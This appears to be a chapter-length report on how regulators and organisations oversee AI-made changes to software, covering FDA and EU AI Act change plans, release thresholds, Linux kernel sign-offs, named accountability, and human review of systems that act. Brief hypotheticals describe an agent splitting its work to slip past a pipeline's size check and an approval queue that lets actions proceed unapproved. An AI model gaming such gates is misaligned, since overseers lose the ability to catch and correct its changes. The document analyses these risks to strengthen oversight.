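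If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again, however, if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, say, a scanner was faulty, but retests need monitoring because an update with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

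A manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application to the FDA if it makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or tests a significant change differently from how the plan specifies. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally unlawful, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption, which will matter once its duties for high-risk systems begin to apply. A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and under Article 43(4) it needs a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as substantial. The provider has to describe them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.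 A hiring system might, for example, adjust its scoring every month within documented limits. (In algorithmic trading, by contrast, EU rules require a designated person to authorise each substantial update.)

The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what such a description must contain, and the two differ more over who approves it. The FDA reviews each planned change to a device. Under the Act, the provider of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company can therefore define the class of changes, approve it and make the changes, so this scheme separates duties less than the other two. Regulators may inspect the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to approve it first.

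### How a pipeline decides on a release

Fixed thresholds let software make the release decision. Suppose the payment company's pipeline sends a small share of its traffic to each new version before releasing it to everyone. Normally 1.0% of requests fail. The new version handles 10,000 requests, and 130 of them (1.3%) fail.

The pipeline has to check whether the extra 30 errors could be due to chance. The standard error measures how much the error rate would typically vary between samples of this size if nothing had changed. Here it is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, so the gap of 0.3 points is about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a result this bad roughly once in 500 trial releases. If the company has set its limit at three standard errors, the pipeline rolls back to the old version, and a developer finds out afterwards.

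This calculation assumes that the company knows its normal error rate precisely and that today is a normal day. Error rates often rise at busy times, so many teams run the old version alongside the new one and compare the two. The comparison is fairer, but both rates now vary by chance. If the old version also handled 10,000 requests, with 100 errors, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 points. The gap would then be only two standard errors, and the same rule would let the release continue. The company would need a larger sample to be as sure as before.

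A limit of three standard errors prevents false alarms but also misses some real faults. If the new version raises the error rate from 1% to 1.2%, a trial of 10,000 requests will trigger a rollback only about one time in five. On a service that handles a million requests a day, the undetected fault would cause 2,000 extra failures daily.

An average can hide a severe failure for a few people. If 20 of the 10,000 requests come from blind customers who use screen readers, and the new version fails on every one of them, the overall rate rises only to about 1.2% and the release goes ahead. To catch this, the company would have to think of those customers beforehand and track them separately.

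Some harms don't appear in the error rate. When the agent mistakenly sets the refund limit at 2,000 euros, the service pays large claims promptly and without technical errors, so the pipeline would classify the release as healthy. A threshold on the total value of refunds would catch the mistake, but only if someone had added one.

### Promoting a retrained model

The company can use a similar test to decide whether a newly trained model replaces the current one. Say its current fraud model misjudges 5.0% of claims. After retraining on recent data, the new model misjudges 4.3% of 10,000 claims that the company kept out of the training. The standard error is about 0.22 points, so the improvement is a little more than three standard errors and the pipeline promotes the new model. A careful company would also require, for instance, that the new model not reject more honest claims in any country.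 It would let the new model score live claims for a week without acting on them, and then give it a small share of the decisions.

The comparison depends on how well the company knows which claims were fraudulent. It may later discover that a claim it paid was false, but it usually never finds out whether a customer whose claim it rejected was honest. If its records count rejected claims as fraud, a model that wrongly rejects new customers will appear to be right about them, and a model retrained on those records will learn to reject them too. The measured error rate could fall every month while honest customers lose money. One way to detect this is to pay a small random sample of the claims the model would have rejected and follow them up.

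### Classes that are too wide, and classes that drift

Badly drawn classes are a particular risk because the people who define or interpret a class often benefit from making it wide. Under FedRAMP, for example, providers classify their own changes. Calling a change adaptive instead of transformative saves a provider six weeks of waiting, so the provider has a commercial reason to choose adaptive when in doubt.

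The order of FedRAMP's questions makes this easier. A provider first asks whether a change is routine and only then whether it is transformative, so it never asks the second question about a change it has accepted as routine. A change that is neither counts as adaptive. In its April 2025 draft, FedRAMP told providers to use the most serious type that probably applied, but the current notification rules don't repeat this. FedRAMP did draft a guide to make the types less ambiguous. Under the Consolidated Rules, providers must also keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request.

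An auditor could use those records to take a random sample of changes, classify them again without seeing the provider's answers, and compare the results. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the auditor can be fairly confident that the provider has misfiled fewer than 5% of its changes. The sample should include changes filed as routine, because agencies are never notified of them.

Classes also reflect the risks that the people who defined them had in mind. FedRAMP sorts changes by their effect on security and privacy. If the payment company sold its service to a federal agency, FedRAMP would not count the new refund limit as a significant change, even if it led to large losses of public money. The agency would need a separate rule to cover that financial risk.

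Drift is harder to see because each change may be within the rules. If the payment company let its agent raise the refund limit by up to 10% at a time, with no upper bound, 17 full increases would take it from 50 euros to more than 250. If each update to a fraud model may make it up to 0.2 points worse, ten updates could make it two points worse. For this reason, the FDA wants manufacturers to compare an updated device with the original version as well as the last one. An absolute limit, such as the company's 250 euros, also guards against drift.

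An agent can cause this kind of drift without intending to evade the rule. If it learns that the pipeline sends back large pull requests and accepts small ones, it may start to split its work. The company should therefore count related changes together, such as all those that serve one request or alter the same setting within a week.

A threshold can also become outdated. A fraud limit that made sense when the company had customers in one country may be much too generous after it expands to five. An expiry date forces someone to review the limit, unless renewal is automatic. Before renewing the rule, the head of payments could read a sample of the changes it allowed and submit a few test changes it should reject, such as a limit of 251 euros or a permitted value with an unrelated edit in the same pull request.

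## The named person who signs

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, may use AI to write code, and AI also helps check it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and the use of several AI models to examine each patch, so that one model's invented findings are easier to weed out. But the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to sign a patch by adding the "Signed-off-by" line, on the grounds that only humans can legally make the certification that line represents.

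### What "Signed-off-by" certifies

The line comes at the end of a patch's description and gives the contributor's name and email address. Whoever adds it certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text reproduced in *Sign your work*. The certificate allows three grounds for submitting code:

- The contributor created the code, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
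- The code builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable licence.
- Another person who certified one of these grounds passed the code on, and the contributor has not changed it.

The contributor also agrees that the project may keep the record, including the name, indefinitely.

The certificate does not cover whether the code works. The kernel project adopted it in 2004, while the software company SCO was suing IBM over claims that Linux contained SCO's code. According to the announcement in LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches*, the certificate would go "a long way toward eliminating doubt" about where the code came from.

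AI-written code does not fit these grounds well. The third needs another person to have certified the code, and a model is not a person. The first needs the contributor to have created at least part of it, which is doubtful when somebody typed one request and submitted the result. A model can also reproduce code from its training data without anyone noticing, so the signer often can't verify what the line certifies. The second ground allows for honest ignorance about licences, but the first does not.

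The kernel's rules partly make up for this by giving the human submitter duties that the certificate doesn't contain. The submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it may not send anything itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that submitters must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the submitter understands the code, and may reject the code without a detailed review if the submitter can't defend it.

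Accountability explains much of why a named person still signs off when software does the checking. A maintainer could ask a model about a patch instead of asking the contributor, and might get a better answer, but the model would face no consequences if the answer were wrong. A contributor who keeps giving wrong answers loses the trust of the people who accept patches. An employer can discipline an engineer, and a court can order a person to pay damages. These reasons for requiring a person would still apply even if software found every bug that a person could find.

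Kernel developers care less about recording how much AI contributed. Under the policy that came out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, contributors were at first supposed to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October 2026 only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the next kernel release carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it off deliberately. Jeff Layton, a developer who proposed removing the tag in July, wrote that nobody had made clear what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). The kernel's page on AI assistants no longer includes the instruction to use the tag, but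 contributors are still expected under the general guidelines to be open about their tools.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a laboratory study of 28 developers who could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that code was machine-generated, they searched and verified more and repaired it better, but their mental workload was heavier. That effect would probably fade if nearly every patch carried a label. Labelling only a minority of AI-assisted patches may be worse than labelling none, because a reviewer could mistake an unlabelled patch for human work and check it less carefully.

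### Four other signatures

Several laws and government rules also depend on a named person, but they attach the name to different things.

| Rule | Whose name | What the person attests or answers for | Penalty | Delegation to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: declaration of conformity | A person signing for the provider | The high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements | For the provider, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Not addressed |
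| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act: certification of financial reports | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | The report is accurate, and they have evaluated the controls behind it | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certification | Not addressed, but nobody may sign on their behalf |
| UK senior managers regime | Each senior manager of a financial firm | The parts of the business listed in the manager's statement of responsibilities | A fine, suspension or ban | Not addressed; managers must delegate to an "appropriate person" |
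| US federal rules on high-impact AI: waiver of a safeguard | The agency's chief AI officer | The safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | None for the officer personally | Not addressed |

The EU declaration of conformity names the person who signs it, but the company is responsible for it. *Annex V* of the EU AI Act requires the declaration to include the signer's name and function, the party they signed for, and a statement that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it. Under *Article 47*, the provider takes on responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, and must keep it up to date. A vendor that builds a hiring system on another company's model therefore declares conformity for the whole system. The Act sets no separate fine for the employee who signs. The declaration also doesn't show whether that employee, who might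 be a compliance manager, has ever seen the system run.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign two certifications of its financial reports. In the first, they certify that the report contains no material falsehood as far as they know, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have evaluated those controls. In the second, which is shorter and carries the criminal penalties, they certify that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. Software can close the accounts, test the controls and draft the report. But the securities regulator's rules bar the officers from having anyone else sign under a power of attorney, so it would be hard to argue that an AI agent could sign for them.

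A chief financial officer who certifies a company's controls vouches for the procedures that should catch a false invoice, without checking every invoice. This is a promising model for a deployment pipeline that releases hundreds of changes a day. The payment company's head of engineering could certify every quarter that its approval gates work, and attach the results of tests with planted errors. One person can investigate that claim, but can't investigate every release well enough to sign for it.

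Under the UK regime, nobody has to sign each decision. Firms file a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators consult it when something goes wrong. To punish a manager under this duty, regulators must show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A conduct rule lets senior managers delegate if they choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. An AI agent isn't a person, so a manager who lets one approve changes to a bank's systems has probably not delegated the responsibility and still holds all of it.

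The US rules come from memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. Agencies using high-impact AI must follow minimum practices that include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. A chief AI officer may waive one of these practices for a particular system, but only in writing and after assessing the risks of that system in its setting. The officer must track the waivers and report them to OMB. An agency must stop using a system that neither follows the practices nor has a waiver.

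The waiver sets aside a required safeguard, which an authorizing official's signature does not. It is also harder to prove wrong than the other signatures, because accounts can be shown to be materially false, but what counts as "an unacceptable impediment" is a matter of judgement. Having to report their reasons to somebody outside the agency may therefore make chief AI officers more careful than the threat of punishment does.

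### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person's name on a form can also protect the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may take the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

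One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so it appeared to have closed. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Another is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

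In both cases the operators made serious mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes, although designers and managers had largely determined what the operators could see and how well prepared they were. Automation had also taken over the routine work that might have kept up the operators' skills, and left them with the rare, difficult moments.

The later case of an Uber test car is closer to a sign-off, because Uber employed the operator specifically to catch the software's mistakes. In 2018 the car hit and killed a pedestrian while driving itself in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. They also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for poorly supervising operators whose attention would predictably drift. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023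 and received three years' probation.

An approver in a deployment pipeline could end up in the same position. If an agent raises the refund limit to 2,000 euros and a developer approves the change along with eighty others that day, the record will show that a person made the decision. The company can then discipline the developer and leave the pipeline unchanged. Jarmak describes how, after an incident, organisations assign responsibility to whoever approved the action or was on call, even when that person lacked the access, tools or time to prevent it. This is a more practical version of Ben Green's complaint that having a human in charge gives people a false sense of security.

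Software approvers have some advantages over a pilot in a stall. As Jarmak points out, a code reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests, look up the history and delay the merge. The crumple-zone argument is also fairly weak against the kernel's rule, because nobody at the kernel project sets a submitter's deadline, and anyone who doesn't understand a patch can choose not to send it. The argument is stronger for an employee whose manager expects 90 approvals by the evening.

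### Whether liability makes firms check

Defenders of named responsibility reply that liability makes companies pay for good checks. Someone who could lose their job or a lot of money over a false statement will demand evidence before signing and ask for the budget to produce it.

The argument depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a bad release would cost the payment company 5 million euros, and a new testing system would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 4%. The system saves 300,000 euros a year on average, so it is worth buying at 200,000. Now suppose the company can settle the matter by dismissing a manager, apologising and paying 500,000 euros. The same system then saves only 30,000 euros a year, and the company won't buy it. The manager badly wants the system but doesn't control the budget. Holding the company or a senior person with money to spend liable encourages better checks,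 while holding a junior approver liable mostly encourages the company to replace that person.

Sarbanes-Oxley is the most studied of the four schemes. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a hundred papers on it and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence for crediting the Act was weak. Companies spent a great deal on controls. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required outside audits of larger companies' controls, so even a clear improvement would not show what the executives' signatures contributed.

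A signer who attests only to what they know has some reason not to find out more, a weakness that an early criminal case exposed. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges that included false certification. His defence was that subordinates had hidden the fraud. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Automation makes ignorance easier, since a manager can truthfully say that nobody mentioned what the agents were doing. The duty to evaluate the controls is meant to address this weakness, but it works only if signers who skip the evaluation are also penalised.

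The failure at the British bank TSB is a better test for deployment decisions because it came from a software release. In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new IT platform, and a significant proportion of them had problems with their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 one of them fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB had enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform.

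Abarca was not a scapegoat in Elish's sense. Obtaining that assurance was part of the job, and the bank's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's. The Uber operator had no say over how the car worked or how many people sat in it, and was the only person prosecutors charged. Three well-known cases can't show how often either outcome occurs, but they suggest that the dispute is largely about who in an organisation should be the named person. Personal liability is easiest to defend for someone who could have paid for a check or postponed the release, and hardest for the last person to operate the system. Punishment is also slow. Five years passed between TSB's failed release and Abarca's fine, and in that time an AI-run pipeline might replace most of the software it manages.

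### When a signature means something

The value of a signature depends on whether the signer has the information, time and competence to judge the change, and the power to stop it. The same applies to the person who approves a trading algorithm or an AI company's model release.

Time is the easiest to check because it takes only arithmetic. If the payment company's head of payments spends an entire eight-hour day signing the 90 changes that come in, each change gets five minutes and twenty seconds. At the average pace of the participants who found and repaired the silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the 90 changes would take sixteen hours. At 720 changes a day, each would get forty seconds. Training and goodwill can't make up for so little time, so the company would have to give the head of payments fewer things to sign, for instance by requiring a signature on the rule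 instead of on every change made under it.

Information is harder to judge, since an AI-written file can look complete and still leave out what matters. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) studied a large industrial company where an agent drafts software design documents. Documents from before the new tools scored 58% on average for quality, and the agent's scored 89%, though better templates and richer source material account for part of the gain. The agent's weakest area, at 79%, was linking each design to the requirements behind it. After trying the system, 11 of 13 practitioners rejected using its output without human review. One warned that the documents looked so polished that reviewers might skip the review.

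Klatt and colleagues recommend concentrating review where the agent had to infer something that wasn't in its sources. For the refund limit, a summary of the code would help the head of payments less than the original request, the new number in euros, and a note that the agent found no record of the fraud department's agreement and assumed it wasn't needed.

A company can test reviewers' competence by asking them, as Jarmak suggests, to predict which resources an action will affect and to identify the rollback path before they see the answers. The head of payments might have to estimate how many more claims a day the service will pay automatically, and explain what happens to money already paid if the company restores the old limit. Somebody who gets both badly wrong shouldn't be signing, however senior they are. A high approval rate also wouldn't prove that the agent needs no supervision.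 In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query but first corrects its time window or its target, so the approval rate is 100% even though the queries would have gone wrong without the corrections.

Organisations take the signer's power to stop the change for granted more easily than any other condition. Jarmak draws on a 2024 framework by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which requires that overseers can stop or alter the action, have access to the relevant evidence, are free to use their own judgement, and intend to do the job. Nobody has validated these conditions as a universal test, but they are useful for checking a particular gate. An approval queue in one of Jarmak's own systems failed to meet them. The queue was meant to reserve certain decisions for a person, and it recorded consent, but actions could go ahead without that consent.

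We can't tell from a single case how common such queues are, but this one shows that the approval records can't reveal the fault. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, an action that waited for approval will usually look the same afterwards as one that didn't. The difference appears only when the reviewer rejects an action.

The payment company can test this by submitting a harmless change in a test environment, having the head of payments reject it, and checking that it doesn't go live by any route. It can then let a second request expire unanswered, and alter a third change after approval to see whether the pipeline requires a new approval. The head of payments should use their own account throughout, because an administrator's account may have permissions that theirs lacks.

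If the test fails, Jarmak sees two coherent remedies. The company can give the signer the missing access, tools, authority or time, or it can move the responsibility to whoever already has them. Suppose the head of payments has formal authority to reject a release, but only the operations engineer on duty can halt one at eleven at night. The company can give the head of payments a working stop button and late-night alerts, or it can have the engineer sign the release, with the pay and the authority to refuse that go with signing.

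## Why a system that acts is checked differently from one that stores or reports

A stop button helps the engineer on duty only until the system's action is complete. It can't bring back a deleted file or a payment that somebody has already spent. The check a system needs therefore depends on what its errors do and how long the company has to find them.

### From storing to acting

The payment company's software stores claims, reports on them, recommends which to pay, and pays them.

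| What the system does | Example of an error | When staff can still catch it | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | The file shows a claim for 40 dollars as 400 | Until somebody relies on the record | Record integrity: protect the record and compare it with the original |
| Reports | The weekly summary understates fraud losses | Until somebody makes a decision because of it | Accuracy review: recalculate the figures from the source |
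| Recommends | The screen shows "pay" beside a false claim | Until a member of staff accepts | A person who judges the claim and can refuse |
| Acts reversibly | The agent freezes an honest customer's account | Afterwards, though harm builds up in the meantime | Monitoring, a stop control and a way to undo the action |
| Acts irreversibly | The agent deletes the only copy of a shop's records | Only beforehand | Approval before action, or a rule that forbids it |

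People can review stored records or reports days later, often by checking a sample. They have less time to check a recommendation because they must do so before accepting it. Once the system acts by itself, a stop control can limit the number of errors but can't prevent the first one. Requiring approval before each action can prevent the first error, but it also delays every correct action. The system then only recommends actions, so preventing an error depends on whether the person who reads the request catches it.

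A system's place in the table depends on what happens to its output. The refund limit is a stored number, but the payment service acts on it thousands of times a day. If the agent emails a report containing customers' names to an outsider, that can't be undone. Other actions can be undone only for a limited time or under certain conditions. A bank may be able to recall a transfer in the first few hours but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money, and a deleted file is recoverable only if the backup works.

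### An agent that pays 600 refunds an hour

Suppose the company's agent pays 600 refunds an hour for an American shop. A faulty update makes 1% of them wrong, and nobody notices for eight hours. By then the agent has paid 4,800 refunds, 48 of them wrongly. At $40 each, the errors total $1,920. The company recovers three quarters of this and loses $480.

Suppose the agent only recommends refunds, and a staff member reads each recommendation before paying. The loss falls to 96 dollars if the reader misses 20% of the errors, but only to 432 dollars if the reader misses 90%. Both arrangements would look the same to an auditor. The testers who approved 86% of Anthropic's dangerous commands were much closer to the 90% miss rate.

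The company could instead let the agent pay and try to notice faults sooner. Because the loss grows steadily until the fault is found, a reader who misses 20% of errors saves as much as a monitor that cuts detection time from eight hours to 96 minutes. If the reader misses 90%, a monitor would save as much by finding the fault just 48 minutes sooner.

Reading every refund is also expensive at this volume. One person reading 4,800 refunds in eight hours would have six seconds for each. At a more realistic 30 seconds, the work takes 40 hours, so the company would need five people. At 20 dollars an hour, this costs 800 dollars, which is more than the fault would have cost if nobody had read anything. The company would also have to pay the reviewers on days without a fault.

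Checking a small sample would cost less but might not find the fault quickly. If staff examine 20 random refunds an hour, they have an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in the first hour and about an 80% chance over eight hours. A program that compares every payment with the original claim would be faster, unless the claim record contains the same mistake.

Approval before action makes more sense for rare, severe actions. Suppose the agent also deletes the records of shops that leave the service, about five times a day. If one request in a thousand is wrong and a wrongful deletion costs 50,000 dollars, the average loss is 250 dollars a day. A monitor that raises an alarm within a minute doesn't reduce this loss. Having an employee spend ten minutes checking each request costs about 17 dollars a day. Even an employee who misses 90% of the errors saves 25 dollars a day, slightly more than the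 check costs, and a careful one saves far more.

These sums include only the company's money. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the company keeps 40 dollars it owes the customer, so it has no financial reason to look for such errors, at least until customers complain or leave. Laws on automated decisions mainly protect people in that customer's position, which is partly why those laws don't follow the table exactly.

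### Preparing a decision and influencing it

The main duties in the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for and whose rights it could affect, not on whether it can act. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't send an email, because employment is one of the eight areas in the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses. The refund agent moves money, but ordinary refunds don't seem to fall under any of the eight areas.

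Within those areas, Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions. As the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) sets out, the system must be intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
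- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people, by assessing their personal characteristics, can't use the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down why it applies and register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report describes many of the examples for employment:

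| Within the exemption | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from CVs | Ranking applicants or matching them to jobs |
| Scheduling interviews | Scoring applicants' answers |
| Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Working out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job |
| Compiling performance records into a report for managers on a fixed date | Setting drivers' pay from demand, passenger ratings and how often they accept trips |

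The systems in the left column mostly store and report information, while those on the right add a judgement about a person or a job's requirements. The boundary is sensible, but it depends on the preparation being accurate. If a CV tool drops an applicant's engineering degree, the recruiter may reject the applicant without opening the original CV. An exempt system still needs an accuracy review, even though the Act's high-risk rules don't require one.

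### Why adding a reviewer doesn't change the category

Under the draft guidelines, having a recruiter make every decision doesn't stop a ranking tool from being high-risk. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it can't change the system's purpose. It can only help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt a system from the category.

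A company whose recruiters read every application closely has the same duties as one whose recruiters accept whatever the tool ranks first, which is hard on the more careful company. But a regulator can establish a tool's purpose before anyone uses it, though not how carefully people will read. In the refund example, the loss with a human reader ranged from 96 to 432 dollars depending on how carefully that person read, which no product description would reveal.

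The draft guidelines also cover systems split into parts. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second compares them with the vacancy, and a third invites the ten best matches to an interview. The provider could describe the first as preparation and the third as scheduling, but together the three agents determine who gets an interview. According to Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat such a combination as a single system if its combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and do the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

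General-purpose agents raise a related problem because their makers often advertise them for almost any use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. If the payment company used its coding agent to sift job applications, the company could have to write technical documentation and declare conformity.

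The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The text was apparently still a draft in early December.

### A stop control, and two people for a face match

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

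These powers suit different kinds of system. An overseer can disregard a recommendation, reverse an account freeze, or stop an agent that is still working. None of these powers helps after an irreversible action, and Article 14 has no general rule requiring a person to approve each action beforehand. Providers have to work out when their system needs prior approval.

Stopping in a "safe state" matters most for systems that act. If a reporting tool stops, its users lose a report. If software that controls a waterworks stops while a tank is filling, the tank may overflow, so the stop procedure has to close the valve first. An agent that moves money has to finish or cancel any payment in progress, or it might pay the same claim again after a restart. A company can test this only by pressing the stop button during a task and checking the system's state afterwards.

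Article 14 does require confirmation before action for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. The system only reports that one face matches another, but the organisation using it may not act or decide on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If each misses 90%, together they still miss 81%, so a second careless reviewer adds little. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph also tend to make the same mistake, and someone who sees a colleague's answer first may agree with it. Having reviewers verify matches separately prevents them from copying each other, but not from being misled by the same photograph.

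The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would be especially harmful.

### When a credit score is a decision

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at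 least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to exclude any system that only reports. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, relied on this reading in a case that began when a bank refused someone a loan. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely the applicant was to repay and sent it to the bank. When the applicant asked how it calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank chose whether to lend.

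The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which had calculated it and knew how it worked.

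Under the ruling, a supplier can't tell from its software alone whether the software reports or decides, because that depends on how customers use it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically but one piece of evidence at a bank that investigates each case. The court set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

When loan officers usually agree with the score, they may be following it, or they may have reached the same view independently. A bank could learn more by giving two groups of officers the same applications and showing only one group the scores. If officers refuse 60% of the low-scoring applicants when they can't see the score and 98% when they can, the score is determining many of the outcomes.

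Human review has different effects under the two laws. A reviewer who actually weighs the case can take a decision out of Article 22's scope, but under the Commission's draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk despite that review. A bank that uses an AI credit score may need a reviewer under both laws, and a reviewer who always follows the score satisfies neither very well.

### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

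In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for banks on models that report a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Banks can check such a model's accuracy by testing its assumptions and comparing its estimates with what later happens. These checks would show whether a fraud model is right about claims, but not whether an agent that uses the model has permission to empty an account, or whether anybody can stop the agent.

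The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also less strict about the models it covers. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new version sets no schedule. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

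An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) objected that bankers must now work out the risks of AI, and of agents in particular, for themselves. Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion, and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that a bank's general risk management still has to cover them. By June, supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

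In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects views but does not set rules.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework suggests classifying uses by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

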